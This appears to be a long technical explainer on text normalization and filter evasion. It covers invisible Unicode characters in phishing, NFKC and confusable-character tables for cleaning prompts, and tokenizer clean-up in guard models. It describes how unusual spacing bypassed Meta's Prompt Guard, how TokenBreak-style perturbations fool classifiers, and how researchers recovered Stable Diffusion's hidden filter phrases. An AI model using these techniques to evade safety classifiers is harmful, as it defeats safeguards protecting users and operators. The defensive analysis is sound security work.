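Rarity is also much less useful as a signal for other invisible characters. Spammers have split words with zero-width spaces and soft hyphens for years, and Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) described invisible characters in the bodies and subject lines of phishing emails. Soft hyphens have an ordinary use in typesetting, so finding one in a message is weak evidence of phishing. Its location may be more informative. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which analyzes current attacks, examined a phishing email with soft hyphens in its subject line and noted that invisible characters are common in the body of such emails but quite unusual in the subject.

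The sender can also stop using a rare character at any time. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) connects these emails to an operation that the security company Fortra had documented in September 2025, which targeted people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. That operation began before the tag characters appeared and continued after they were gone. The fall in hits after May 15 therefore reflects how often the sender used tag characters, and the amount of phishing may not have fallen. The search queries that Microsoft published for its customers use sender name and sending pattern rather than tag characters, partly because the database they run on doesn't include the text of the emails.

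### Why one stray character matters

A simple keyword filter compares code points one by one, so an invisible character between two letters of "funding" prevents a match. Adding the altered spellings to the keyword list doesn't help much. The word has six gaps between its letters, so even one kind of invisible character, used at most once per gap, produces 63 altered spellings.

A machine-learning classifier can have a similar problem, because it reads text in pieces and the extra character may split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Microsoft suggests that classifiers were the more valuable target and explains how the trick could affect them, but gives no measurements of the effect.

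Deleting invisible characters before matching solves the problem for keywords, because all 63 spellings turn back into "funding", the original keyword. The filter has to delete whichever invisible character the sender chose, so Microsoft advises removing zero-width and other invisible characters along with the tag block.

This seems to conflict with the Unicode Consortium's older advice to replace unwanted characters with a visible substitute. That advice was for a program that checks text before passing it to other programs, which might delete characters later. In an email, the recipient's screen in effect deletes the character by drawing nothing for it, so the filter has to delete it too to check the word that the recipient will read. A substitute in the middle of "funding" would break the word, and the keyword would still not match.

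A filter that uses the rarity of tag characters as a signal must check for them before deleting them, because deletion destroys the evidence that they were there. It should also delete them only from a copy, so that the recipient can still get the original message with the Welsh flag intact. Even a very broad deletion then does little harm, because nobody reads the copy. For an AI assistant, Microsoft advises cleaning the text before the assistant receives it. The assistant then reads the cleaned version, which means accepting some damage to flags or writing exceptions for them.

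Defender can also check what the recipient sees by taking a picture of the message and extracting the visible text, which contains "funding" in one piece. This would be useless for the rule's original purpose, because instructions hidden in tag characters don't appear in the picture.

### How much the gap mattered

The campaign was large but not exceptional. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first three months of 2026, or about 92 million a day. The campaign's peak of 2.37 million was equal to about 2.6% of that daily average.

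The evasion also seems to have had little success against Microsoft's filters. According to Microsoft, over 99% of the messages were flagged by other layers of protection that did not rely on detecting the tag characters. These layers included sender and link reputation, checks on whether a sender is genuine, and spam and phishing classifiers. TNW concluded that the evasion had failed.

That is probably right for Defender's customers, but the figure measures how well all the layers worked together. It doesn't compare the emails with identical ones that had no tag characters, so the characters may have weakened one layer while others made up for it. The figure also doesn't apply to a company that relies mainly on keywords. Even for Microsoft, 1% of the peak day's volume is about 24,000 messages, although the tag rule may have caught some of those.

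The sender also sent nearly all of the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate and widely used marketing platform, to benefit from its good reputation. About 92% came from a single block of internet addresses, which a filter couldn't ban without also blocking newsletters from the platform's honest customers.

Microsoft shared its findings with ActiveCampaign before publishing them. ActiveCampaign replied that it had tested the technique on its own content-moderation systems, which gave messages the same verdicts with or without the invisible characters and treated heavy use of such characters as suspicious in itself. Microsoft's 99% figure lacks this comparison, though ActiveCampaign's test was of a different filter. The result isn't entirely reassuring, because the platform had still sent millions of these emails. If its systems worked the same way in February, the tag characters made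 no difference there, and plain offers of "funding" would have gone out just as easily.

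## Unicode normalization and look-alike tables used to clean prompts

Deleting invisible characters from an altered "funding" restores the keyword only if the remaining letters are ordinary ones. A sender can also substitute visible characters, such as the full-width Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. Unicode normalization can convert variants of the same letter to a single form, and Unicode's table of confusable characters matches different letters that look alike. Developers can apply either to prompts, but the Unicode Consortium made the table for comparing short names, and the stronger forms of normalization change the meaning of some ordinary text.

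### The four normalization forms

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent texts encode the same characters in different ways, and software should display them identically. For example, é has two encodings. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants of a character that differ in form or use, such as the superscript ² and the ordinary 2.

Unicode has four normalization forms because software can choose either kind of equivalence and can store accented letters either whole or split. In the names, C stands for composition (whole letters), D for decomposition (split letters) and K for compatibility. The table shows what happens to ẛ, a long s (an old form of the letter s) with a dot above, used in traditional Irish type.

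| Form | Result | Code points | Meant for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFC | long s with dot, whole | U+1E9B | storing and exchanging ordinary text, including web pages |
| NFD | long s, then dot | U+017F, U+0307 | processing that handles accents separately, such as sorting |
| NFKC | modern s with dot, whole | U+1E61 | identifiers, such as usernames |
| NFKD | modern s, then dot | U+0073, U+0307 | loose searching, where plain and styled spellings should match |

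NFD separates the dot from a dotted long s. NFKD does the same and also replaces the long s with a modern s. NFC and NFKC start with the same steps as NFD and NFKD, respectively, and then recombine the letter and the dot. After NFKD or NFKC, nobody can tell from the text that it once had a long s.

### What NFKC changes

Of the Unicode normalization forms, NFKC helps most against disguised keywords. It turns full-width Latin letters into ASCII, bold mathematical letters into plain ones, and the single character ﬁ into an f and an i. A filter that searches for "funding" can then find the word even if it was written in full-width or bold mathematical letters.

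NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic а (U+0430), which looks the same as a Latin a in most fonts. The two letters belong to different alphabets, and Unicode defines no canonical or compatibility equivalence between them. If someone writes "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters, NFKC leaves the word unchanged, so it still doesn't match the Latin spelling. Merging look-alikes would also break ordinary Russian. The Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B, but it stands for a V sound and its lower-case form is в.

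### The skeleton algorithm

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called UTS #39, deals with look-alikes in identifiers, which are strings that refer to one specific thing, such as a username or a domain name. Its table maps many characters to a "prototype", a character or short sequence that represents everything with that appearance. The prototype of the Cyrillic а is the Latin a, and the prototype of œ is o followed by e. A character with no entry is its own prototype.

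To compare two names, software computes a "skeleton" for each:

1. Convert the name to NFD.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The Latin and the part-Cyrillic "paypal" both have the skeleton "paypal", so a website can refuse the part-Cyrillic one. The full version of the algorithm first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, which matters for names that contain Hebrew or Arabic letters because these run from right to left.

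The table changes plain English too. It maps m to "rn", the digit 1 and capital I to a lower-case l, and zero to a capital O. The words "modem" and "modern" therefore have the same skeleton, "rnodern". That match is a useful warning if the words are usernames, but skeletons are hard to read as text. For example, "Call me at 10 a.m." becomes "Call rne at lO a.rn."

The Unicode Consortium calls skeletons "a hodgepodge of different scripts" that are unsuitable for display, and says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". This rules out using skeletons as cleaned text even for names, which the table was made to compare. Skeletons can also change with each version of Unicode, so a website that stores them has to recompute them when it upgrades. Before version 7.0, because of production errors, applying the table twice sometimes gave a different result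 from applying it once. Spotify had the same kind of problem with nodeprep.

### What the table covers

Contributors built the confusables table by using programs to search large numbers of fonts for characters with identical shapes. Volunteers, including native speakers of languages with other writing systems, supplied further lists. The Consortium dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes and extended the rest by transitivity, so if A looks like B and B looks like C, A and C count as confusable. For example, the dotted i and the dotless ı count as the same because they look alike under an accent. They are separate letters in Turkish, so *ılık* (lukewarm) and *ilik* (marrow) are different words with the same skeleton.

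The Unicode Consortium's look-alike table was meant mainly to cover characters that the Consortium allows in identifiers. A website that follows the Consortium's rules for names rejects obsolete, technical and other uncommon characters anyway, so it loses little if the table omits them. A chatbot usually accepts all of these characters, so the table's gaps matter more for a prompt filter that uses the table without the rules.

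In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the developer paultendo used image comparison to look for Latin look-alikes missing from Unicode's table. Of the 793 characters, 377 resembled l, i or j, which are little more than vertical strokes, so the count may overstate how many would fool a reader. The count also doesn't measure how many a language model would read as the Latin letter, which is what matters for a prompt filter. The table has the same limitation, since its makers judged characters by how they look to people.

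The table can match one code point with another code point or with a sequence, but it can't record that two different sequences look identical. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Tamil word *shri*, which can begin with either of two letters. These letters normally look quite distinct, but on some very common platforms the two spellings of the word look exactly the same.

In May 2026 the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the look-alike table for Unicode 18.0. According to the beta notes, these included corrections and additions from a large backlog of public suggestions, with an emphasis on pairs in which at least one character is allowed in identifiers. Ordinary Latin letters are allowed, so the emphasis covers any character that looks like one, however rare. Pairs of two rare symbols have lower priority.

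The Consortium also removed many unused lines. These were for characters that NFD always replaces, so the skeleton algorithm never looked them up. But some software uses the table without the algorithm. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo found that django-registration, which handles sign-ups for Django websites, looks up each character of a username without normalizing it first. Software like this could lose some matches when it adopts the shorter table.

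The Unicode Consortium is still adding to its table of look-alike characters. In April its technical committee scheduled one Arabic pair for version 18.0 but left a batch of Chinese pairs for a later version. On September 24, eight days after version 18.0 came out, someone submitted more look-alike Chinese characters, and the Consortium now plans to add nine further groups.

### The long s and 30 other conflicts

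NFKC and the confusables table sometimes convert the same character to different letters. For example, eighteenth-century printers used the long s (ſ) in words such as "Congreſs". Unicode treats it as a compatibility version of s, as the character page *U+017F Latin Small Letter Long S* notes, so NFKC converts it to s. The confusables table maps it to f, which it resembles more closely.

| Steps applied to "Congreſs" | Result |
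| --- | --- |
| NFKC, then the table | Congress |
| The table, then NFKC | Congrefs |
| The skeleton algorithm | Congrefs |

The step that runs first determines the letter, because it leaves nothing for the other step to convert. The skeleton algorithm produces an f because it uses NFD, which does not change the long s.

*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, lists the long s, 16 styled versions of capital I, seven styled zeros and seven styled ones. For instance, NFKC changes a bold mathematical I to an ordinary I, while confusables.txt changes it to a lower-case l.

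Most of these conflicts disappear if software runs NFKC and then the full table. The ordinary I, 0 and 1 have their own entries in the table, so NFKC turns a bold I into I and the table then turns it into l, as it would with the table alone. Only the long s ends up different. If the software also lower-cases the text between the two steps, the 16 versions of I become i, which the table leaves unchanged, and 17 characters end up different.

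The figure of 31 is for Unicode 16.0. Removing unused lines in version 18.0 should not have changed it, because NFD leaves all 31 characters unchanged, but the corrections and additions may have. In February 2026 Paul Wood (paultendo) sent the list to the Unicode Consortium. In his report, which appears in the Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026), he asked for a note in UTS #39 about combining the two tools and said that the mappings themselves were correct. The Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists only minor changes to the standard's text, and none concerns combining the tools.

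At first, paultendo treated the 31 entries as dead code, because software that runs NFKC first never reaches them. A survey of systems that check for look-alikes changed that view. The Chromium browser uses NFD when it checks domain names. The Rust compiler uses NFC, because mathematicians may want two forms of the letter pi as separate variables and NFKC would merge them. None of the systems surveyed ran NFKC as part of the table lookup. paultendo's library, namespace-guard, now includes a table of about 1,400 entries and a filtered version with 613 for software that has already applied NFKC.

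According to paultendo, the conflicts don't affect security, because a name such as "ſteve" always gets flagged. This is true of software that rejects any name containing a look-alike character. But software that only compares skeletons would convert "ſteve" to "fteve", find no such user, and accept the name even if "steve" already exists.

### Whole prompts

Systems that check names can be strict, because people can pick another name if theirs is refused. Prompts are longer, come in every language, and often contain the distinctions that normalization and look-alike tables remove.

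NFKC turns "What is 2⁵?" into "What is 25?", so a model that receives the cleaned text gets a different question. It replaces the Chinese comma with an ASCII one. It also splits a common Thai vowel, found in the word for water, into two characters. A Thai keyword filter will then miss any keyword that contains this vowel, unless the developer also applies NFKC to the keyword list.

Converting a prompt to its skeleton does much more damage. The algorithm's second step deletes the zero-width non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium shows that without this character, the Persian for "a letter" reads "names of". The third step turns the Russian word *сор* (litter) into "cop". It also turns the English word "malware" into "rnalware", so a filter that searches the skeleton for "malware" will miss it unless the developer converts the keywords to skeletons too.

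Rejecting look-alike characters instead of converting them isn't much better. The namespace-guard library rejects any name that contains one of its 613 look-alikes, which include the Cyrillic а. Applied to prompts, the same rule would block almost everything written in Russian. Checking whether a word has a possible look-alike in another alphabet is also too broad, since the Unicode Consortium expects it to flag "a large number of legitimate strings" in both Latin and Cyrillic.

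Narrower uses of normalization cause fewer problems. OpenAI's personal data filter normalizes unusual character forms, which makes sense for email addresses and phone numbers because a full-width digit in a phone number means the same as an ASCII one. Microsoft's advice to normalize before matching likewise concerns the text a filter searches, which can be a copy of the prompt.

### The order of the steps

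If NFKC runs after a filter, it can create the characters that the filter was meant to block, as lower-casing did with "DELETE" in the gatekeeper example. It turns a full-width "delete" into the ordinary word, and full-width angle brackets into the ones used in HTML tags. It can also make text exceed a length limit that was checked earlier. Unicode has a single character for an Arabic phrase that follows the name of the Prophet Muhammad, and NFKC expands it to 18 characters.

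Lower-casing should come after NFKC. Unicode has both capital and small bold mathematical letters but doesn't define them as upper- and lower-case versions of each other, so lower-casing leaves the capitals as they are. If NFKC runs next, it turns them into ordinary capitals, which a list of lower-case keywords won't match. Spotify's raised capitals became "BIGBIRD" in much the same way. A second NFKC pass at the end handles the rare cases where lower-casing leaves text unnormalized.

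Sometimes a later program normalizes the text without the developer asking. Python applies NFKC to variable and function names in code, but paultendo notes that it doesn't normalize names passed as strings to some of its functions. A safeguard that checks an assistant's code before it runs has to normalize the first kind of name but not the second to match Python's behavior.

For prompts, a reasonable design sends the original text to the main model and gives the filter two copies. The filter applies NFKC and lower-casing to the first copy, then searches it for keywords. It converts the words in the second copy to skeletons and compares them with the skeletons of the keywords. The search catches keywords in which a long s replaces an s, and the skeleton comparison catches those in which it replaces an f. The skeleton comparison will also produce false positives, such as matching "modern"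 to the keyword "modem". To reduce such matches, the developers of Ergo, a chat server, removed the rule that turns m into "rn" from their version of the algorithm.

A developer can reduce them further by comparing skeletons only for words that mix alphabets. Under UTS #39, a word is mixed-script if no single writing system contains all of its characters. "Paypal" with two Cyrillic letters is mixed, while ordinary Russian and Persian words are not. Japanese isn't mixed either, because the Unicode Consortium counts its combination of scripts as one writing system. The test ignores bold mathematical letters, which belong to no particular script, but NFKC handles those in the first copy. It flags some harmless names, such as "Toys-Я-Us", and misses words written entirely in look-alikes from one alphabet, such as the Consortium's example of "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters.

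## Text clean-up inside the tokenizers of guard models

A guard model's tokenizer often cleans text that the prompt filter has already cleaned, so a developer can plan every step of the filter's clean-up and still not know what the guard model receives. The tokenizer's clean-up rules usually come from the general-purpose language model that the guard model was built on. Researchers wrote those rules to make translation and text classification more accurate. The main model's tokenizer may follow different rules.

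### The stages of a tokenizer

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, maintains widely used software for running them. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) divides tokenization into five stages, of which the first three matter most here:

1. The normalizer standardizes the text, for instance by turning "HELLO World" into "hello world".
2. The pre-tokenizer splits the text into rough chunks, usually words and punctuation marks.
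3. The tokenization algorithm cuts each chunk into the numbered pieces of the model's vocabulary.

One of the other two stages adds markers the model expects, such as one for the start of the text, and the other turns numbers back into text. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, only the tokenization algorithm is required, so a tokenizer may have no normalizer.

Many text classifiers are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its documentation, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), illustrates the stages with the text "John Johanson's,". The normalizer changes it to lower case, and the pre-tokenizer puts spaces around the punctuation, which gives "john johanson ' s ,". The algorithm then splits the surname into "johan" and "##son", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

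BERT's tokenizer takes its definition of punctuation from Unicode and adds ASCII symbols such as $, which Unicode does not class as punctuation.

### Three ways to cut "pugs hug"

No vocabulary can hold every word, so tokenizers keep common words whole and build rarer ones from fragments. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains the three main methods with a tiny training text where "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

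BPE (byte-pair encoding) starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. For example, if u and g are the most common pair, occurring together 20 times, then "ug" is the first new piece.

WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it divides each pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts. Every "s" in this text follows a "g", so "gs" scores 5 / (5 × 20) = 0.05, while "ug" scores 20 / (36 × 20) = 0.028. WordPiece therefore merges "gs" first.

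Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a long list of candidate pieces and removes the ones that contribute least to describing the training text.

The methods also differ in how they split a new word. BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them. WordPiece takes the longest piece that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. Unigram gives each piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest overall probability.

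The table shows the result for "pugs hug", with four merges each for BPE and WordPiece and one round of removals for Unigram. "Pugs" isn't in the training text. (Several pairs tie for WordPiece's second merge, and the table takes the first.)

| Method | Pieces longer than one letter | "pugs hug" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BPE | ug, un, hug, pun | p, ug, s, hug |
| WordPiece | gs, hu, hugs, hug | p, ##u, ##gs, hug |
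| Unigram | hu, ug, un, hug, pun, ugs, hugs | p, ugs, hug |

All three keep the familiar word whole, but each splits the unfamiliar one in a different way. Real vocabularies are much larger, so most common English words stay whole. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 pieces, and newer models often have well over 100,000. In an example from SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, a vocabulary of 1,000 pieces splits "telescope" into six.

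### What normalizers discard

The "uncased" version of BERT changes text to lower case and strips accents, so "café" becomes "cafe". According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, its version of BERT's clean-up also removes control characters and turns every kind of white space into an ordinary space. By default, SentencePiece keeps case and accents but applies a variant of NFKC, the normalization form that turns full-width letters into ASCII, and collapses repeated spaces.

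These clean-up steps save room in the vocabulary. A tokenizer that preserves case may need separate entries for "hello", "Hello" and "HELLO", which leaves the model fewer examples of each to learn from. BERT's documentation says the uncased version is typically better unless case matters for the task, as it does for finding names. For languages with non-Latin alphabets, it recommends a multilingual version that doesn't normalize text.

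Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, describe their library's tokenization as "lossless", which could mislead a security engineer. They define the term with an equation:

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

Encode turns text into numbers, and Decode turns the numbers back into text. The guarantee covers only text that the library has already normalized, so the numbers don't show whether a user typed a word in full-width or ordinary letters. An engineer investigating an attack therefore needs the original message as well as the tokens.

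SentencePiece stores its normalization rules in the model file, alongside the vocabulary. Kudo and Richardson wanted a model to give the same results everywhere, and they wanted to be able to improve the default rules without affecting existing models. This prevents the kind of accident that Spotify had after a routine upgrade, but it also means that a guard model doesn't benefit from later corrections to the rules.

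Developers can easily misjudge what these rules do. SentencePiece implements only part of NFKC and leaves some sequences of combining marks unchanged, according to its *Use custom normalization rule*. The Python tool for inspecting normalization has its own white-space settings, which are off by default and override those in the model file, according to the current SentencePiece documentation. A developer who uses the tool to check a guard model's input may therefore see repeated spaces that the model never receives.

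### Two tokenizers for one message

Guard models inherit their tokenizers because reusing a base model takes much less computation than training a new one. Training the large version of BERT took four days on up to 16 of Google's specialized AI processors, but adapting it to a new task takes an hour at most on one of them. During training, the model learns what each numbered piece means, and swapping the tokenizer loses much of what it learned. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, the documentation for another text-processing library, describes lower-casing as "a property of the model" that uncased models require and cased models must not use.

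The main model has its own tokenizer, and the one for Meta's Llama models does not normalize its input, according to Hugging Face's guide to version 5 of its software. Suppose a guard model based on uncased BERT screens messages for Llama. If one user writes "résumé" and another writes "RESUME", the guard model receives the same tokens from both, while Llama receives different ones.

This clean-up often helps, since the guard model doesn't have to learn every variant of a word separately. It causes problems when the discarded detail changes what the main model does, or when the guard model splits a message into pieces it can't interpret while the main model can still interpret the message. The main model is usually much larger and trained on far more text, so it can interpret more kinds of unusual input.

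Tokenizers can differ in how they handle even a stray space. In an example from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, the sentence "Hello, how are you?" has two spaces before "you". BERT's tokenizer ignores the extra space, while GPT-2's keeps it as a separate piece. GPT-2 also uses byte-level BPE, which can encode any character from its bytes, while a tokenizer without this fallback replaces rare characters with an "unknown" token.

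Until recently, developers couldn't easily check for these differences. Hugging Face describes the tokenizers in the previous version of its software as "black boxes." To find out how one normalized text, users had to search data files or outside documentation. Since version 5, which the company described in December 2025, developers can read each tokenizer's main settings in its code.

### Meta's Prompt Guard

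Meta released Prompt Guard, a small guard model, in 2024 to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Meta built it on mDeBERTa, a multilingual Microsoft model, and kept its tokenizer. In July 2024, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence found that unusual spacing made Prompt Guard miss nearly all of 450 attack prompts that it otherwise caught, according to SC World's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*.

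The training seems to have caused this at least as much as the tokenizer did. The researchers compared Prompt Guard with the original mDeBERTa and found that Meta's training had substantially changed how the model represented some words typical of attacks, but had barely changed how it represented certain other pieces. The classifier had therefore learned little that would help it recognize an attack that reached it in those pieces.

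Meta replaced the model with Prompt Guard 2 in 2025. The launch announcement on Hugging Face lists "tokenization resistant to adversarial attacks" among the improvements. This phrase doesn't specify the method, which could involve the normalizer, the way the tokenizer splits words, or the training examples. Meta's overview, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, concentrates on other changes, such as a second, smaller version for English text and a simpler label scheme with only "benign" and "malicious".

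Prompt Guard 2 can read 512 tokens at a time, as counted by its own tokenizer. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. A developer who measures the segments with the main model's tokenizer may make some of them too long, and the guard model won't check any text that the software cuts off.

### Treating spaces as noise

One way to make a guard model resistant to unusual spacing is to treat spaces as noise. The mildest version is SentencePiece's default, which collapses repeated spaces into one. This rarely matters in ordinary prose, but in Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together. A guard model with this clean-up can't distinguish two programs that differ only in how deeply their lines are indented.

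BERT's tokenizer also ignores any space before a punctuation mark. Its documentation describes this as an advantage because many older English tools change "Johanson's" to "Johanson 's", and the tokenizer produces the same pieces for both.

Deleting every space is the most drastic version. It restores words that someone has split, much as deleting tag characters restored "funding" in the phishing emails. But it also joins separate words, so "A fun dinghy ride" becomes "Afundinghyride", which contains "funding".

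Deletion that joins words can also confuse a classifier. In a SentencePiece vocabulary, a piece at the start of a word normally includes the space before it, so the "world" in "Hello world" is a different piece from any "world" in "Helloworld". A classifier trained on normally spaced text would therefore receive unfamiliar pieces for a harmless message.

A developer can reduce the damage by running the classifier on both the original message and a copy without spaces, then flagging the message if either result is positive. This doubles the computation and increases false positives. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the two never flag the same one, together they wrongly flag 2%.

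### Choosing another model family

A guard model's tokenizer may affect how easily altered text causes the model to fail. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), a study for the security company HiddenLayer, tested nine classifiers. Small automated changes to the text caused no failures in the Unigram models and the most failures in the WordPiece models. The paper recommends Unigram models as the best defense against such changes.

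However, the comparison didn't vary the tokenizer separately from the rest of the model. All the BPE classifiers belonged to the RoBERTa family, the WordPiece ones to BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones to DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. These families also differ in their pretraining, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole result.

Prompt Guard is also a reason for caution, because it failed on unusual spacing even though it belongs to the DeBERTa family. Schulz and colleagues also mention earlier work in which other changes to the text caused errors in Unigram models, including Prompt Guard 2, although the main model often couldn't fully interpret the altered text either.

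Switching families can also lose more detections than it saves. On 1,000 unaltered messages from a game about tricking a chatbot, HiddenLayer's Unigram classifier for prompt injection flagged only 35.6%, while the BPE classifier flagged 62.2%. The automated changes reduced the BPE classifier's detections by about 2%, so it still caught about 61% of the messages, far more than the supposedly safer Unigram classifier. (Some of the messages were probably harmless, so the true detection rates may be higher.) For spam and toxic comments, the Unigram classifiers also did best on unaltered text, so switching would have been an easy decision.

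### Re-cutting the text

Schulz and colleagues also tested a repair that keeps the existing classifier:

1. A Unigram tokenizer cuts the message into pieces.
2. The software looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary.
3. If the piece is there, the software uses its number. If not, the classifier's own tokenizer cuts that piece further.
4. The classifier receives the resulting numbers as usual.

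This requires no retraining. Across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, the automated changes defeated an average of 12.63% of detections, down from 33.09%. Most of the improvement was in the WordPiece models, where the average fell from about 56% to 18%, compared with a drop from about 11% to 8% for the BPE models.

These results are better evidence than the nine-model comparison that it matters how text is split into tokens, because each classifier stayed the same and only its input changed. The splitting isn't the whole explanation, though, since the WordPiece models still failed fairly often with Unigram's tokens.

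Schulz and colleagues report no running time or false-positive rate for this repair. The extra tokenizer is probably fast compared with the classifier. False positives are a more serious concern, because re-cutting also changes how harmless messages are split, and the classifier wasn't trained on text split this way. A developer would need to test the repair on ordinary traffic before using it.

### Counting characters per token

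A third repair leaves the guard model unchanged and flags text that the tokenizer cuts into unusually short pieces. BPE learns its pieces from natural language, so it needs many more of them for text in a cipher than for ordinary English of the same length. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) turns this into a filter based on the average number of characters per token in a message.

They demonstrate it on 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer produces 128 tokens from the original, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the same tokenizer produces 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

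For the main test, Zychlinski and Kainan encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including this cipher and writing the text backwards. With the tokenizers of four popular models, the filter distinguished ordinary from encoded prompts with overall accuracy of 99.7% to 99.9%. The filter adds almost no computation, because the main model's tokenizer has to process the message anyway.

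The false-positive rate is less impressive, although it can only be estimated from the accuracy figures. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, each tested against an equal number of ordinary prompts. The identical scores suggest that the errors were the same ordinary prompts each time, in which case the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would get about 8,000 false alarms. The rate could be higher for users who paste in tables of figures, because many tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits or fewer.

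Chinese and Arabic cause a bigger problem because ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token, so the simple threshold no longer separates it from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, to recognize such text. GPT-2's tokenizer often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes separately to at least one placeholder character. A greeting of three Chinese characters becomes six tokens, which decode to at least six characters in total. The ratio of decoded length to original length is therefore at least 2 for this greeting, compared with exactly 1 for English text.

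This lets the filter recognize Chinese and Arabic messages and leave them alone. It also means the filter doesn't protect against encoded text in those languages. Zychlinski and Kainan left such text out of their study because they saw little evidence that these attacks work.

Averages can also hide a short encoded passage in a long message. If a message has 1,000 ordinary tokens averaging 4.8 characters and 50 encoded ones averaging 2, the overall average is still about 4.7. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest applying the threshold to a sliding window of, say, five tokens. A message of 500 tokens contains 496 such windows, and a single serial number or unusual surname could set off the filter in one of them. They illustrate the method with one example and don't measure how often such false alarms would occur.

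None of the five encodings used unusual spacing, so the accuracy figures don't cover the weakness in the first Prompt Guard. Text with very irregular spacing would probably also have few characters per token. The filter is less suited to detecting the small changes in HiddenLayer's tests, which leave most of a message as ordinary English and barely affect its average characters per token.

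## Stable Diffusion's image filter and its 17 sexual concepts

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, came with a filter that measured how closely each finished picture resembled 17 hidden phrases. Its developers added the filter to the code only three days before Stability AI released the model to the public on August 22, 2022. That fall, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the phrases and reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that all of them were sexual.

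### Comparing a picture with a phrase

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts a picture or text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. It was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector for a photo of a dog should be closer to the vector for "a dog" than to the one for "a bridge".

The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

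cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

Here v · c is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |v| is the length of v. The score is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The filter's code, which Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces, checks each finished picture in four steps:

1. CLIP converts the picture into a vector, v.
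2. The filter compares v with three "special care" vectors, which all stand for depictions of children. If any similarity is above its threshold, an adjustment, a, changes from 0 to 0.01.
3. The filter compares v with 17 concept vectors, each made from a phrase. For a concept c with threshold t, the score is cos(v, c) − t + a.
4. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the user gets a black image.

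The adjustment has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A special-care match never blocks a picture by itself, so an ordinary photo of a child should pass.

The table works through an example with real thresholds and made-up similarities. Assume the other 14 concepts score lower.

| Phrase | Similarity | Threshold | Usual score | Score with a special-care match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
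| "sexual" | 0.165 | 0.18 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| "nude" | 0.185 | 0.19 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| "explicit content" | 0.150 | 0.19 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

Usually this picture passes. If it also resembles "young child" closely enough, the score for "nude" rises above zero and the filter blocks it.

A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, which is a noticeable match because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Each phrase covers a cone of directions around its vector, and the filter's category is everything inside at least one of the 17 cones.

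The thresholds set the width of the cones but don't mark a natural line where nudity begins. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert's note for the model's documentation, describes them as "hand-engineered". A comment in the code warns that strengthening the filter also makes it more likely to block harmless images.

### Recovering the list

Anyone could read the filter's code, but it contained the phrases only as vectors. Rando and colleagues treated the vectors like scrambled passwords. If a password is a common word, an attacker can recover it by scrambling a whole dictionary and looking for a match.

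The researchers ran the same version of CLIP on the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of swear words and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. A similarity of 1 meant they had found a phrase. The computation took about a minute on one graphics processor. They guessed two-word phrases, such as "explicit content", from the closest single words.

They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, including "nude", "porn", "nsfw" (not safe for work) and "18+". Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three special-care concepts.

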